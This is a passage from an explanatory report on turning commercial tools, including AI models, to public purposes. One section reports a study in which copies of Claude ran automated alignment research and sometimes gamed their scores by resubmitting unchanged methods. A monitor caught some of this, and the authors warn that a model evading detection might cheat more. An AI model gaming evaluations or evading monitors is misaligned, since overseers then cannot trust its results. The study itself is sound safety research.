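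| Ivermectin | Free at once, but 13 years before the main African programme reached 20 million people | Merck for tablets, others for most of the delivery | Continued supply |

A slow process can use up much of a patent's term before the public gets access. Patents lasted 17 years at the time of the Bell decree, and the ones it covered had an average of only seven and a half years left. The public pays no fees if it waits for a patent to expire, which is why hospitals could use cheap dexamethasone in 2020, but people with HIV would have died waiting for the patents on their drugs to expire.

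A donation can depend on a company's goodwill for decades, which a government can avoid by buying the patent. Ivermectin has little effect on the adult worms that cause river blindness, so communities need at least 15 years of annual treatment to stop the disease spreading, according to *Preventive chemotherapy as a strategy for elimination of neglected tropical parasitic diseases*. Merck has kept its promise to donate the drug for much longer than that, but patients would have had little recourse if a new chief executive had ended the donations. Some donations are harder to withdraw, such as an open-weight AI model that people have already downloaded.

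### Does forced access discourage invention?

Drug companies object that they will attempt fewer inventions if governments can take away the profits from successful ones. Suppose a drug costs $300 million to develop, has a one-in-four chance of success, and would earn $1.6 billion if it succeeds. The expected return is $400 million, so the company goes ahead. If the company then expects a 50% chance that governments will force it to license the drug everywhere, cutting those earnings to $400 million, the expected return falls to $250 million. That is less than the development cost, so the company drops the project, and nobody can count the patients the drug would have saved.

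The size of this effect depends on where governments force access. If they do it only in poor countries that would supply 5% of the earnings, the expected return is still $380 million and the company develops the drug. An order that covers only existing patents cannot prevent inventions already made, but it may discourage new ones if companies expect more such orders.

Bell did not cut its research much after 1956. It built on its own patents slightly less, but this drop was less than a third of the increase in other companies building on them. Its total number of new patents was only a little below what Watzinger and colleagues would have expected. Bell was unusual, though, because regulators allowed it to earn a set return on its investments, so it had less reason to save money on research than a drug company that depends on its patents. It could also still charge for new inventions.

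Watzinger and colleagues also summarise studies of what happens when other patents lose their force. Work building on the patented inventions rose by about 10% to 20% in chemistry and biotechnology and by 50% after courts struck patents down, but did not change for patents on genes. The 50% figure may be high because people go to court over unusually important patents. All these studies measure whether others build more on an old invention, not whether its owner, or other companies that see what happened, will invest less in the next one.

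*Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?* (Baten, Bianchi and Moser) examines how forced licensing affects patent owners. During and after the First World War, the United States let American companies use German patents without the owners' consent. German inventors later patented more in the affected fields, possibly because they faced new competition. But the finding may not apply if a government forced licences every few years, because companies would plan for that, whereas they may treat a wartime seizure as a one-off.

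HIV research continued after 2001 and produced dolutegravir, among other results. This is weak evidence that forced access did no harm, because research on some other drug may never have started, but it fits the example in which companies keep their profits in rich countries. The objection has less force for diseases that mainly affect poor people, since companies expect little profit from them anyway. River blindness got a good drug largely because there was a market for treating worms in animals. A government or foundation could give companies a reason to look for treatments for such diseases by promising in advance to buy a successful patent. Kremer's auction alone would not be enough, because companies would bid very little for a patent on a drug whose patients cannot pay.

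## What does it take to make a commercial tool serve a new purpose?

To serve a new purpose, a commercial tool has to fit the new task, and someone has to test whether it does, pay for the work, and have the authority to carry it out. Access alone is not enough. Merck's river blindness tablets were free, but health workers still needed a way to measure doses without scales. Five well-known attempts to redirect commercial technology met these conditions to very different degrees.

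### Dexamethasone and Covid-19

Dexamethasone was already cheap and off patent in early 2020, and doctors could legally give it to patients with Covid-19, but nobody knew whether it would help. The drug suppresses the immune system, which can damage the lungs in a severe infection, but a suppressed immune system may also take longer to clear the virus.

RECOVERY, a British trial that compared several possible treatments for COVID-19, took less than three months to establish whether dexamethasone helped patients. It enrolled patients from 176 National Health Service organisations. Between 19 March and 8 June 2020, it randomly assigned 2,104 patients to 6 mg of dexamethasone a day for up to ten days and 4,321 to usual care alone, according to *Hydroxychloroquine and dexamethasone in COVID-19*. If doctors had chosen who received the drug, they might have given it mainly to the sickest patients,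 which would have made it look less effective than it was.

Dexamethasone's effect depended on how much breathing support patients needed. Among those on mechanical ventilators, 29.3% of the dexamethasone group died within 28 days, compared with 41.4% of the usual-care group, according to *Dexamethasone in the Treatment of COVID-19*. The drug prevented about one death for every eight of these patients treated. Among patients who received oxygen without a ventilator, the rates were 23.3% and 26.2%. Among those who needed no oxygen, 17.8% of the dexamethasone group died, compared with 14% of the usual-care group, although chance could explain that difference.

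Averaged over all patients, the death rate fell by 2.8 percentage points. If doctors had seen only this average, they might have given dexamethasone to everyone in hospital with Covid-19, including the quarter of patients who needed no oxygen and did not benefit.

The trial also had to run long enough. *Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial* recounts that by 28 May the independent committee monitoring the results could see that the drug seemed to reduce deaths overall but harm patients who needed no oxygen. The committee wanted complete data before any announcement, and the final evidence of harm was weaker. The dose mattered too. *Higher dose corticosteroids in hospitalised COVID-19 patients requiring ventilatory support (RECOVERY)* later reported that higher doses harmed patients who were on oxygen but had no ventilator or similar support.

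No company had much reason to pay for a trial of dexamethasone against Covid-19. Suppose a trial costs $10 million and leads hospitals to buy a million extra courses of a drug, at a profit of $1 each. If ten manufacturers share the sales equally, the one that paid for the trial earns back $100,000. A patent on the new use would help little, because doctors could still prescribe a rival's identical tablets. The National Institute for Health Research, a public body, supported the RECOVERY trial instead, according to *Dexamethasone Treatment for Covid-19, a Curious Precedent Highlighting a Regulatory Gap*. The health service already employed doctors who could enrol patients and then act on the result.

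### Google Flu Trends

Google keeps records of what people search for, which help it improve its search engine and sell advertising. In 2008 it began using them to estimate flu levels in the United States. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, already tracked the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. Google could publish an estimate immediately, whereas the CDC published each week's figure six days after the week ended and often revised it later.

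To build the service, Google compared 50 million common searches with the CDC's figures and kept the 45 that matched best, according to *Social media*, a review of tools for tracking outbreaks. But it had little more than 1,000 CDC figures to compare them with, according to *Survey data and human computation for improved flu tracking*. With so many searches and so few figures, some searches will match by coincidence. Even if only one irrelevant search in 100,000 did, that would be 500 searches, far more than the 45 Google used. Google's engineers had to remove searches about high-school basketball, for example, because the basketball season overlaps with the flu season.

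Early reports put the accuracy of Google Flu Trends at 97%, but by February 2013 its estimate of the share of doctor visits related to flu was more than double the CDC's. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) gave two main reasons. One was "big data hubris", the assumption that a huge quantity of data can replace traditional data collection. The other was that Google kept changing its search engine. For instance, when it began to suggest related searches, it may have led healthy people to search for flu treatments. News about a bad flu season could have had the same effect. Outsiders could not fully check these explanations because Google never published the complete list of the 45 searches it used.

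Google had good commercial reasons to keep changing its search engine, since a better one attracts more users. But measuring flu from searches requires the same illness to produce roughly the same searches each year. The search data therefore suited flu measurement less well than the early results suggested.

Google's data still had some value. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, compared Google's estimates and the CDC's first figures with the CDC's final ones. In the 2012–13 season, Google's average squared error, a measure that gives large errors more weight, was 33 times that of the CDC's first figures, but in the other seasons it was only about 2.5 times as large. They then used the CDC's figures from recent weeks to correct Google's estimates. This cut the error by 80% for 2012–13 and by 44% in the other seasons they tested. In those other seasons,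 the corrected estimates were more accurate than the CDC's first figures.

Lazer and colleagues had also concluded that regular correction would have solved most of the problem. A correction is easier to design after a failure, but Google could have seen from the CDC's figures that its estimates were too high, even without knowing exactly why.

Google had the money and authority to make such a correction, but tracking flu was a sideline. It revised the model in 2009, 2013 and 2014, then closed the service in August 2015 without giving a reason. Health officials had no say in how the search engine worked or whether the service continued. They could still use the CDC's figures, so the closure did less damage than it would have if Google's service had replaced the CDC's.

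### Togo's Novissi programme

Togo's government also used commercial data for a public purpose, but it ran the programme itself. When Covid-19 arrived in 2020, the government wanted to send cash to people in need but had no register showing who was poor. Its programme, Novissi, first paid about 510,000 informal workers in the area around the capital, Lomé. It chose informal workers, such as street vendors and taxi drivers, because the lockdown had stopped many of them from working. The government then wanted to help the poorest people in the country's 100 poorest cantons, or small districts. Even with support from the charity GiveDirectly, it could afford to pay only 29% of the people who registered there.

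*Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers helped choose aid recipients in Togo. They identified the poorest cantons from satellite images. Togo's two mobile phone companies then supplied records of calls, texts, data use and mobile payments. The researchers surveyed 8,915 phone users about their households and possessions, used the answers to estimate how poor each one was, and trained a model to predict this from phone records. They could then use the model to give every active subscriber a poverty score.

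They also used the survey to compare the model with other methods. The table shows what share of the poorest 29% each method would have missed.

| Method | Share of the poorest missed |
|---|---|
| Phone records and machine learning | 53% |
| The poorest occupations | 59% |
| The poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% |
| The poorest cantons | 67% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68% |
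| Random choice | 70% |
| Informal workers, as in Lomé | 78% |

A phone company can easily work out how much a customer spends, but choosing people by their spending was barely better than choosing them at random. The phone records became much more useful once the researchers trained a model on a poverty survey, which the phone companies had never needed for their own business. The Lomé rule did worst partly because the government had designed it for a different task, finding people who had lost work because of the lockdown.

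Even the best method missed more than half of the poorest people. The true error may differ, because the researchers had to estimate poverty from household details instead of measuring what people consumed. They were also evaluating a system they had helped to design. In a simulated national programme, the phone model would have missed 50% of the poorest, while a well-calibrated scoring system based on a full household register would have missed 37%. But Togo had no such register and could not have built one during the pandemic, so the phone model was still better than the government's other options.

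These tests covered only phone users. In rural areas, 71% of men and 33% of women owned a phone in 2018–19. People could, however, register with their own SIM card on a borrowed phone. Aiken and colleagues found that the model did not wrongly exclude women more often than men, but that finding does not cover women without access to a phone.

Other people never registered, so the model could not select them. About 40% of voters in the eligible cantons tried to register, and 72% of those succeeded, after four attempts on average. The model then identified 47% of the poorest. If these three steps were independent, the programme would have reached only about 14% of the poorest voters in those places. The steps overlap, so this figure is rough, but it shows that a better model could have solved only part of the problem.

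The government also depended on the phone companies for the records and for delivering the money. It needed current records, because precision fell by 10% to 14% when the records or the model were about 18 months out of date. That drop was nearly as large as the model's whole advantage over choosing people by district, so if the companies had stopped sharing records, the government would soon have lost most of that advantage. But customers have reasons to want limits on sharing. The researchers replaced phone numbers with codes, yet acknowledged that someone might still identify some people from their calling patterns.

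### Britain's telegraphs

Dexamethasone, Google's search records and Togo's phone records all had to be put to a new use. Britain's telegraphs were still used to send messages after the Post Office took them over in February 1870, but the public purpose was to serve more places and charge less.

Meyer (1907), in *The British State Telegraphs*, gives an account of what followed. He was an American economist who opposed state ownership, so he had reason to dwell on the losses. Even his figures show that the service expanded and became cheaper. The telegraph companies had 2,155 offices in 1869, while the Post Office had 3,761 in 1878. The number of offices in London rose from 95 to 334 in the first year. A 20-word message then cost one shilling, or 24 cents, anywhere in the country. The companies had charged twice that for the longest distances within Great Britain, and more for messages to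 Ireland.

The number of messages rose from about 6.5 million in 1869 to 26.5 million in 1879–80. This is weaker evidence of success than it looks, because traffic had already grown about 16% a year under the companies between 1855 and 1866. At that rate it would have reached about 30 million by 1879–80, though that growth might not have lasted. The new offices are better evidence that public ownership made a difference, because the companies had been reluctant to build lines that would lose money.

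The government paid far more than it had first expected. In 1868 it estimated that buying and extending the telegraphs would cost $15 million to $20 million. It paid the telegraph companies about $29 million, mostly at twenty times their profits for 1867–68. By Meyer's estimate, it paid the railways another $10 million or $11 million for their rights over the lines along their tracks. Frank Scudamore, the Post Office official behind the plan, had predicted that extending the network would cost $1 million, but it cost $8.5 million. He also expected running costs to be 51% to 56% of revenue, but they averaged 92.5% up to 1901.

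Parliament had relied on an untested forecast, and the Post Office's own history gave reason for caution. Scudamore cited penny postage, the cheap national letter rate Britain introduced in 1840, as a success to copy. It had more than doubled the number of letters within a year, but net revenue from them fell by more than two-thirds and did not recover until 1863.

By 1880–81 the telegraphs earned enough to pay the interest on their purchase price, so Meyer does not blame that price for the later losses. Parliament then overrode the government and set a price of 12 cents for 12 words. It also raised wages under pressure from telegraph workers, who could vote. The Post Office therefore had limited control over the income and costs of the telegraphs it ran. Between 1892–93 and 1905–06, running costs exceeded telegraph revenue by about $10 million, before interest.

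Whether that was a failure depends on what the public got for its money. The telegraphs carried roughly 80 million telegrams a year, at a running loss of a little under one cent each. Taxpayers might reasonably pay that to keep remote villages connected, but they were also subsidising newspapers and people who bet on horse races. The economist W. Stanley Jevons had supported nationalisation, but in 1875 he complained that much of the extra traffic was trivial, including, he had heard, men telegraphing for a clean handkerchief.

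### The Lucas Plan

Unlike the Post Office, which owned its telegraphs and could extend them, the workers behind the Lucas Plan wanted to redirect factories they did not own. Lucas Aerospace made aircraft equipment, and about half its output was military. It laid off about 5,000 people between 1970 and 1975. Shop stewards (union representatives chosen by their fellow workers) from its 13 sites had formed a committee called the combine.

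In January 1976, the combine published a plan of some 200 pages that proposed 150 products the company could make instead of weapons (McLoughlin, 2017, *Socially Useful Production in the Defence Industry*). These included kidney dialysis machines, heat pumps, a bus that could also run on rails and a vehicle for children with spina bifida. There were also designs for wind turbines and hybrid power packs, according to MayDay Rooms, an archive that holds papers from the campaign.

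Management refused, replying that defence cuts had barely affected the company and that military aircraft were socially useful too. It would not meet the combine to discuss the plan and told the workers to use the existing union channels. Ministers gave them similar advice. But the confederation of engineering unions would not recognise the combine, because the confederation's constitution made no provision for such committees. Tony Benn, who had encouraged the workers as industry minister in 1974, had by then moved to another department.

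The plan most obviously lacked someone with the authority to carry it out. The workers could design a heat pump and build a prototype, but they could not order a factory to make it. They also had no committed source of money. They expected the state to be the main customer, but no ministry agreed to buy the products. Les Huckfield, one of the ministers who dealt with the combine, warned that a large conversion would take about five years and that new markets could require heavy investment. The government also had reasons not to push the company, since the defence industry provided jobs and, by Huckfield's account, exports worth about £850 million a year.

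It is less clear whether the products would have succeeded if management had agreed. Grahame Thompson, who reviewed a book about the plan in 1982, thought that the plan covered too many products and that a working prototype did not prove anyone could make a product profitably. The Lucas Aerospace Combine Shop Stewards Committee (1976) accepted that some of the products would be better suited to facilities elsewhere in the parent company. Heat pumps, wind turbines and hybrid vehicles have since become large industries, so the workers were good judges of what people might want. But this does not show that an aircraft-equipment company could have made those products at a reasonable cost in the 1970s.

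### Comparing the five cases

| Case | Fit with the new task | Testing on the new task | Funding | Operator with authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dexamethasone | Good for patients on oxygen or ventilators | Large randomised trial | Public research money and health budgets | Yes, doctors and hospitals |
| Google Flu Trends | Partial, and it changed with the search engine | Good early results, too little correction later | Google | Yes, but flu was a sideline |
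| Novissi | Partial, but better than the alternatives | Survey comparison with other methods | Government and charity | Yes, but phone companies held the records |
| British telegraphs | Good, because the task hardly changed | Technology proven, finances only forecast | Users and taxpayers | Yes, but Parliament controlled prices and wages |
| Lucas Plan | Unknown for most products | Some prototypes, no production | None secured | No |

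Funding and an operator with authority appear necessary, though this is partly a matter of definition, since no tool can serve the public for long unless someone can pay for it and run it. Authority alone was not enough for Google, which had more control over its tool than Togo's government had over the phone records but less reason to keep the public service going.

The need for testing seems to depend on how much the task changes. The Post Office could extend the telegraph without testing whether it carried messages, although a trial of the new prices might have exposed the weak forecast. Dexamethasone needed testing in Covid-19 patients because doctors had no experience of using it for that disease. Google Flu Trends needed repeated tests because both the search engine and people's habits kept changing. A tool that fits its new purpose poorly may still be acceptable if the alternatives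 are worse, as in Togo, so requiring a fixed level of accuracy makes little sense.

Five cases are too few to support much more than this. If dexamethasone, Novissi and the telegraphs count as successes, a feature found in half of all such projects would appear in all three by chance one time in eight, even if it made no difference to the outcome. The failures are also hard to interpret. The Lucas Plan lacked both money and authority, so we can't tell which mattered more. Like the disasters that researchers study, these cases are also famous partly because of how they ended.

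RECOVERY allows a fairer comparison, at least for fit. Its early versions also tested the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine, the antibiotic azithromycin and the HIV drug combination lopinavir–ritonavir. All were already on sale, and the trial gave them the same kind of test as dexamethasone, with the same public support and in many of the same hospitals. Unlike dexamethasone, none of the three reduced deaths.

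## Can commercial AI systems be turned to public ends?

Governments and researchers have reused commercial AI in at least four ways. They have used a company's published results, built on a company's open-weight model, changed a platform's ranking from outside, and used a company's model for safety research. These approaches leave the company with very different amounts of control.

### AlphaFold's free predictions

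Proteins are chains of smaller molecules that fold into complicated shapes, and the shape largely determines what a protein does. Finding one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. In 2020 Google DeepMind showed that its AI system AlphaFold 2 could predict many shapes almost as accurately as an experiment. The company had trained it on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein shapes that scientists had worked out over about fifty years, mostly with public money.

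In 2021, Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's code and worked with EMBL-EBI, a publicly funded European institute, to open a database of predicted protein shapes. Within about a year the database covered more than 200 million proteins. Anyone, including drug companies, can use it if they credit the source. The predictions have helped scientists map the pores that let molecules into a cell's nucleus and study a protein that a malaria vaccine might target. The scientists still needed experiments, because a protein's predicted shape does not show what it does in the body.

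Google DeepMind cannot withdraw this licence from people who follow its terms, but it can attach different terms to later versions. AlphaFold 3, published in May 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including possible drugs, which makes it more commercially valuable. At first, scientists could use it only through a website that did not let them test potential drugs, according to Human Progress' *AI Protein Prediction Tool AlphaFold3 Is Now More Open*. Isomorphic Labs, a Google DeepMind spin-off, was itself using AlphaFold 3 to look for drugs. Google DeepMind said the website balanced research access against commercial interests. Scientists objected that they could not reproduce the results, and Google DeepMind released the code that November.

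Google DeepMind still controls the trained parameters of *AlphaFold 3*. According to the application form, the company offers them free for non-commercial use, at its "sole discretion". Users must get them directly from Google, so one laboratory cannot pass them to another. The University of Manchester, for example, has installed the software, but on its *AlphaFold 3* page it tells its researchers to get the parameters from the company.

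Scientists had a way around these terms. In November 2024 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1, a model of similar accuracy that companies can use too. The team could build it because Google DeepMind had published its method and the Protein Data Bank was open to everyone.

### Adapting a model or training a new one

SEA-LION is a family of language models for Southeast Asia from AI Singapore, a national programme based at the National University of Singapore. AI Singapore trained the first versions from scratch in 2023, then switched to adapting companies' open-weight models. *OpenSeal* (2026) traces later versions to models from Meta, Google and Alibaba. Version 4.8, from September 2026, starts from Nemotron 3, made by the chip company NVIDIA.

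*SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes how the team continued training two Nemotron models on Southeast Asian languages, translations, code and reasoning problems. This stage used 32 GPUs, the specialised chips that run most AI, for 114 hours on the smaller model and 187 hours on the larger one. At $3 per GPU-hour, it would have cost about $29,000, excluding salaries, failed attempts and a later stage of training. The smaller model's score on a set of tests in Southeast Asian languages rose from 46.1 to 51.6, and the larger one's rose from 49.3 to 63.4. AI Singapore develops those tests, so an outside check would be useful.

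Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre chose to train models from scratch. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes two models, each trained on 15 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training the larger one took roughly 1,200 times as much computation as this stage of adapting both SEA-LION models.

| | SEA-LION v4.8 | Apertus |
|---|---|---|
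| Starting point | NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 | New model |
| Training text | 150 billion tokens for one model, 33.5 billion for the other | 15 trillion tokens for each model |
| GPUs | 32 | Up to 4,096 |
| Who chose the original training text | NVIDIA | The Swiss team |

The extra cost gave the Swiss team control over what went into the model. The team left out text from websites whose owners had told AI companies not to collect it, including text copied before the owners objected. About 40% of the training text was in languages other than English. The team also published its code and the scripts for rebuilding its training data, so outsiders can check its work.

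AI Singapore had to accept some of NVIDIA's choices. The most awkward was the tokeniser, which splits text into the units a model processes. Nemotron's tokeniser turns Khmer, Lao and Tamil text into about five times as many tokens as an earlier SEA-LION tokeniser did, so the model takes longer to process the same document and can consider less text at once. The team kept the tokeniser because replacing it would also have meant changing parameters that NVIDIA had already trained.

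Each team chose its own tests, so the published scores don't show which approach works better. Both teams also rely on open-weight models, which trail the best closed ones. In late September 2026, Xiaomi reported that its leading open-weight model scored 46 on an index of benchmark results kept by the firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, a closed model, scored 58. That gap may matter a lot for difficult programming but much less for explaining a clinic's opening hours in Khmer.

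### Reordering posts on X

Outsiders can sometimes reorder posts on a social media platform without the owner's help. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024; final version in *Science*, 2025) did this on X during the American election campaign, as they report in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*.

The 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that intercepted X's recommended posts before they appeared. A language model checked the political posts for eight features, such as hostility to the other party or support for political violence, and flagged those with at least four. The extension made no changes for the first three days. For the next week, it moved flagged posts far down the feed for some people and added more of them for others, while control groups kept X's order.

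People who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.1 points warmer on a 100-point scale than their control group did. Those who saw more rated it 2.5 points colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect to about three years of change in American attitudes. The estimates are imprecise, since the true improvement could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 points. The final survey came a day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted.

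A larger experiment, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), found a smaller benefit. It tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X over six months. On average, the rankings reduced a combined measure of hostility between parties by about 0.03 standard deviations, which is very little. Users also reported slightly fewer good experiences, and the rankings had no detectable effect on their well-being or knowledge of the news.

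These experiments also bear on whether a less divisive feed would cost a platform money. The 2024 version of the Piccardi study found no clear change in how much people used X, but the published version reported that people with less hostile feeds spent less time on it, according to ScienceBlog. In the larger study, people spent 0.37 minutes less a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X. The commercial cost may be small, but it probably depends on the platform and the new ranking.

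An extension works only in a web browser, so it misses people who use the phone app. It also mostly has to work with posts the platform has already selected. X itself can do much more. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, claimed in August 2026 that one change to the formula had cut posts designed to provoke anger by an order of magnitude. Outsiders cannot easily check that claim, and X could reverse the change without telling anyone.

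### Commercial models as safety researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open-weight models, including sycophancy, deception and obeying harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards. Five copies of Claude worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each copy would read earlier research, propose a training method, train the small model for about half an hour and receive a score, then use the results to choose its next attempt.

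The researchers hid one test for each problem from Claude to check whether a method had changed the model's behaviour or only raised its scores on the tests Claude was targeting. Claude's top-scoring method beat the original model on all ten hidden tests. The methods the researchers selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 safety researchers, covering seven of the ten problems. Claude's best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours on average. But the comparison favoured Claude, because the human researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a score. Claude's result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck probably raised it. The low cost is more striking. At about $4 an hour each, five copies of Claude working for 48 hours would cost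 about $960, plus the cost of the GPUs.

Claude sometimes cheated. The monitoring system, which also relied on Claude, flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, in most cases because a copy of Claude had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the flagged methods was among those that Chen and colleagues reported as the best. They warn that a model trying harder to avoid detection might cheat more without being caught.

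They also state several other limits:

- The approach needs a failure that someone can already measure, and a good test score does not guarantee good behaviour in real use.
- They did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.
- They checked for lost ability only in mathematics, college-level knowledge and following instructions, so a method could have damaged something else.
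- The 28 researchers may not represent the strongest in the field.

The first limit is the most serious for catastrophic risks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much safety research involves judgments that are hard to check, so automated research could look convincing but contain errors that both people and AI miss. A developer who wrongly believed the problem was solved might then release a dangerous model.

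Chen and colleagues published their code, so outsiders can repeat the main experiment, but not a second one in which Claude Sonnet 5 made training data for an early, unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.8. That version reached 65% on a safety test, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released. Anthropic decides who can work on its unreleased models and whether to use what they discover. It also had an interest in a good result, since one of the three researchers worked there and another was in its fellowship programme.

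### Publicly owned computing

Switzerland could train Apertus because it already had a large public supercomputer. Several other governments want to give researchers similar resources, but their projects are at different stages.

| Project | Latest known stage |
|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, Britain | Opened in July 2025 with about 5,400 NVIDIA GPUs |
| National AI Research Resource, United States | Pilot since January 2024; by the end of 2025 Congress had not passed a bill to make it permanent |
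| CalCompute, California | A September 2025 law asked for a plan by January 2027, but only if the legislature funds the work |
| AI "gigafactories", European Union | Announced in February 2025 with a proposed €20 billion fund; 76 expressions of interest by that June |

Public computing reduces a public body's dependence on cloud companies, but not on chip makers. The American pilot relies partly on contributions from NVIDIA, Microsoft and other companies. Even the Swiss team trained Apertus on NVIDIA's chips, using software based on NVIDIA's own.

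The public also needs a way to use the models. A nonprofit service, the Public AI Inference Utility, began offering Apertus and SEA-LION online in 2025, at first with donated computing. EuroStack, a much more ambitious proposal from 2025, calls for European chips, cloud services and software, at an estimated cost of €300 billion over ten years. Anthropic alone has committed to spend more than twice that amount, nearly all of it on computing. A government that wants to match the frontier developers would therefore need far more money than one that wants good models for its schools and hospitals.

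### Terms, withdrawals and inherited flaws

A public body that rents a model can lose access to it, much as Togo's government could have lost the phone records it used to distribute aid. Stray and colleagues tested five rankings, two of which relied on Perspective, a free Google service for classifying comments. Google has said it will close the service after 2026. Even if the company offers a replacement, someone has to test the replacement for the public task.

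Downloading an open-weight model avoids this problem, but the licence may still exclude some users. Meta's licence for Llama 4, released in 2025, did not let companies based in the European Union build on the models, because all of them could process images as well as text. Companies that rent out closed models also set conditions. Anthropic forbids customers from using Claude to train competing models, which could stop a public agency from using it to improve a competing public model.

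A public body can correct some inherited flaws cheaply. Claude's half-hour training runs suggest that sycophancy in a small model is one of them, at least once someone has noticed it and can measure it. Nemotron's tokeniser is harder to fix because the rest of the model depends on it. A public body that trains a new model avoids the supplier's mistakes but can make its own. Hernández-Cano and colleagues warn that Apertus can still invent facts and produce toxic text, and that anyone who wants to use it should test it extensively first.

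### Who gains from reuse?

The best argument for reusing commercial models is that people get something useful much sooner. NVIDIA had already paid for most of Nemotron's training, so AI Singapore could spend its money on languages that bring NVIDIA little income. If AI Singapore had insisted on a fully public model, speakers of those languages might have waited years for one that was no better. This public money can also pay for more testing, which companies have less reason to do for small groups of users.

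Critics reply that companies release models for commercial reasons, and that public reuse helps those companies succeed. Every ministry that adopts Nemotron may add to the demand for NVIDIA's chips. Public employees also learn to adapt models instead of training them, so a government may lack the skills to replace a supplier that stops releasing models or changes its terms. Reuse saves so much that it can be a sensible choice for each ministry even as it makes the country more dependent on its suppliers.

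Open-weight models also help people with harmful aims, who can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. The effect of openness on the AI race is less clear. In Gan's model, the race slowed when companies published all their findings about AI capabilities.

SEA-LION's history supports both sides. AI Singapore stopped training its own models from scratch, as the critics would expect, but it has since used models from four companies, so no single one can easily dictate terms. Apertus could give governments similar bargaining power, even if a commercial model performs better. Cheap Indian copies strengthened Brazil's position when it negotiated over HIV drugs, and a working public model could do the same for a ministry negotiating with an AI company.

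The danger of relying on a commercial supplier depends largely on how quickly a public body could replace it. AI Singapore has switched suppliers several times. Biologists had a substitute for AlphaFold 3 about six months after its release. A researcher who wants to rank X's posts differently has no alternative supplier, because X controls access to the posts.
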